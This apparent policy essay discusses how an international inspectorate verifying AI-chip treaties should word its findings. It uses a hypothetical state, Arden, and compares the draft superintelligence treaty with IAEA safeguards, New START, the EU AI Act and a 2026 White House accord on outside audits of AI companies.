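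If Arden had let inspectors confirm the chips at site C, and the unexplained shipment had contained only 600 chips, the inspectorate could have issued the fourth statement. Inspectors would still need to keep a running total of unexplained chips, since ten such shipments would add up to 6,000.

The treaty should set the minimum size of hidden site that the inspectorate reports on, and it should be the same for every state. If inspectors chose the size after seeing the evidence, they could find one at which almost any state would pass. They could help Arden, for example, by reporting, perhaps truthfully, that they found no indication of a hidden site with 20,000 or more chips. If a second, larger size is useful, the inspectorate should report on it for every state.

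Arden may have refused the visit for reasons unrelated to hidden chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, describes how the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation. Inspectors could then report that Arden had broken its duty to admit them, without claiming to know what is in the building.

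### What should happen after "no conclusion"?

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings, starting with the mildest. Inspectors can ask for an explanation, then concentrate their checks on the organisation or site concerned, then ask for more intrusive access than usual. In an extreme case, they can demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centres while they investigate.

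In Arden, inspectors would first ask the trading company for its customer's name, then look for the serial numbers abroad. If they found all 6,000 chips in a data centre that another state had since declared, and also settled the question of site C, Arden could receive the fourth statement again. For site C, they could offer to limit the visit to counting chips and testing a sample, with no access to the work the chips do.

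The draft treaty goes further by requiring a state to turn its chips off if the treaty's technical body judges that the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance about how they are used. Inspectors or approved instruments must then confirm that the chips stay off. This gives states a strong reason to cooperate, because a data centre that nobody can check earns nothing. The incentive is weaker for a state that has already removed the chips from the building, because it loses little by shutting the building down.

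### Should the inspectorate publish a category or a probability?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that no check will be perfect, so a conclusion that a state complies can only be probable, for instance 90% likely. Publishing that probability would let governments see how strong the evidence is, which identical wording hides.

But to publish such a figure, the inspectorate would have to rate governments by how likely they are to cheat, which the IAEA has promised its members not to do.

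The inspectorate could avoid that problem by publishing only the detection probability, which describes its own work. But this could help a state cheat. Suppose the inspectorate has a 95% chance of finding a site with 5,000 chips and a 20% chance of finding one with 1,000. A state that reads this will see that it should split 5,000 chips equally among five sites, which lowers the chance that inspectors find at least one site from 95% to 67%, if the searches are independent. A well-informed state might work this out anyway, but the inspectorate should not help it do so.

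Reporting results in categories also protects secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a test of a company's declared work leaks least if its only output is yes or no. More detailed results would help inspectors resolve doubts but could reveal algorithms or small amounts of data.

The statements should probably treat the two kinds of check differently. When inspectors sample chips or records from a known list, they can calculate the detection probability, and publishing it does little harm, so the second and third statements include it. Inspectors have no reliable figure for the search yet, so the fourth statement should name the size and the general methods, and member governments should receive any measured detection rates in confidence.

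### Who should draw the conclusion?

The IAEA draws its own conclusions, whereas treaties between the United States and Russia usually leave this to the two governments. New START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, had no inspectorate, so each side inspected the other and judged for itself. In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance because Russia was refusing inspections. Russia had long complained that it could not confirm that the United States had converted some of its launchers and bombers, and no neutral body could settle either complaint.

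The draft treaty on superintelligence combines the two models. An international technical body would collect the declarations and coordinate inspections, but the United States and China would each run their own verification and assess compliance themselves. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. Inspectors would mainly grant or refuse permission. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations. The articles on chip registers, chip use and inspections contain no set wording for a finding about a state as a whole.

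There are good reasons to leave the conclusion to governments. They can add intelligence they would never share with an international body, and they bear the consequences of a mistake. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let an outside official decide for them whether the other was secretly training a powerful model. Each also has its own view of how much risk it can accept.

On the other hand, a government may have reasons to find a violation or to overlook one. Most countries also have no intelligence service that could search for hidden data centres, and the draft promises the complete information only to the two leading powers. The draft would let either power block special inspections of suspicious sites on its own territory, because these need the consensus of a council on which both sit. If both powers found it convenient to ignore a violation, other members might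 never hear of it.

The inspectorate could issue the first four statements and the sixth, since they describe what it did, found or could not do, and nobody is better placed to report that. All members should receive these statements. The fifth also requires a judgement about what the search might have missed. Governments should make that judgement themselves until there is a tested detection rate and a nearly complete chip balance. Smaller states would lose a simple verdict, but they would know what evidence the larger ones were using.

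### One standard or a plan for each state?

A single set of checks for every state would be easy to understand and hard to manipulate. In principle, 5,000 chips can do the same work in any country, so one can argue for inspecting every state equally closely. Critics of the IAEA's state-level approach feared unequal treatment, and the costs did differ widely. In 2014, according to the IAEA, 54 states that had an additional protocol but no broader conclusion accounted for about 8% of the safeguards budget, while the 55 states without a protocol accounted for more than 20%, for about the same amount of nuclear material.

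But the same checks would give better evidence in some countries than in others. In a country that imports all its chips, inspectors can learn a great deal from foreign sales records. In China, which also designs and makes its own, they would need access to factories. A country with no large data centres and little spare electricity needs far less attention than either.

The draft treaty would allow different methods for different data centres, depending on how likely they are to be used for AI work and how sensitive they are. At the more sensitive ones, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and rely more on instruments. This is a sensible concession to military secrecy, but a government that wanted to cheat might well cheat at a military site.

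Plans can differ as long as the statements mean the same thing everywhere. The treaty could set the same size and minimum detection probability for all states, and let inspectors choose how to achieve them in each. If instruments at a military data centre had only a 50% chance of revealing missing chips where the standard was 95%, the inspectorate should issue the sixth statement for that site. The second statement would mislead readers who assumed it rested on the usual evidence.

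### Why a statement about chips cannot certify that a model is safe

Even if inspectors could prove the fifth statement, it would not show whether any AI model was dangerous. The commentary on the draft treaty says the drafters would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these before training. The drafters use computing power as a substitute because the number of operations in a training run is much easier to define and measure.

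Scher and Thiergart likewise write that the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk. A small model that specialises in designing pathogens could do more harm than a large one that translates novels. The proxy also gets worse as researchers learn to train better models with fewer operations.

Existing models are another problem. The commentary estimates that by mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the treaty would ban new training runs. Developers had openly released many of these, and anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A state could therefore have no large undeclared site and still use a dangerous model in a small one. The commentary also considers it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

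Inspectors could test declared models as well as count chips. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: inspectors must know that they have the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and the test must actually measure the danger. More secure chips could help with the first two. On the third, they warn that the science of testing models is still immature, so inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties even if everything else works.

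Arms control inspectors have sometimes had an easier task than AI inspectors would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty could distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons, because the two carried different arrangements of warheads. The paper argues that no comparable way exists to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they occur. Research into the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

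Baker and colleagues make the same distinction. Inspectors might verify that a model scored below a certain level on a particular test, but someone else has to show that this level protects the public. The inspectorate should therefore add one sentence to every statement: "This finding concerns AI chips and their recorded use, and does not certify that any AI system is safe."

### What outside checkers of AI companies have to certify

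Some governments already want outsiders to check AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes it as one page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

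The accord requires an outside auditor to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is narrower than assessing whether the company's models are safe. The company decides what it intends its controls to do, so modest controls could pass. The text does call for "robust" controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Two auditors could therefore reach the same favourable finding after very different amounts of work. The companies have promised to meet and develop standards, which might reduce this difference.

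Under the accord, the auditor does not have to certify that the company has disclosed all its models, training runs or chips. An auditor who tests whether monitoring works may come across an unmonitored model, but could give a favourable opinion without looking for one.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring completeness. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the condition for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If the Commission learns of such a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. Other articles allow the Commission to demand information, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incomplete information.

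These rules make the company responsible for complete reporting and let the Commission punish omissions. They do not require the Commission or its experts to certify that a company has reported every model. The Commission can act on a hidden model once it learns of it, but it does not have to state how likely it is to learn of one.

An international inspectorate would probably also start with the narrower statements. The proposal for an IAEA for AI leaves trial inspections of data centres until its fifth phase, and notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only thirteen years after its founding. In its first years, an AI inspectorate could collect declarations, confirm holdings at sites that admit it, and report openly where it could reach no conclusion. If it began with the fifth statement to reassure the public, the first hidden data centre discovered would also cast doubt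 on everything it had checked.
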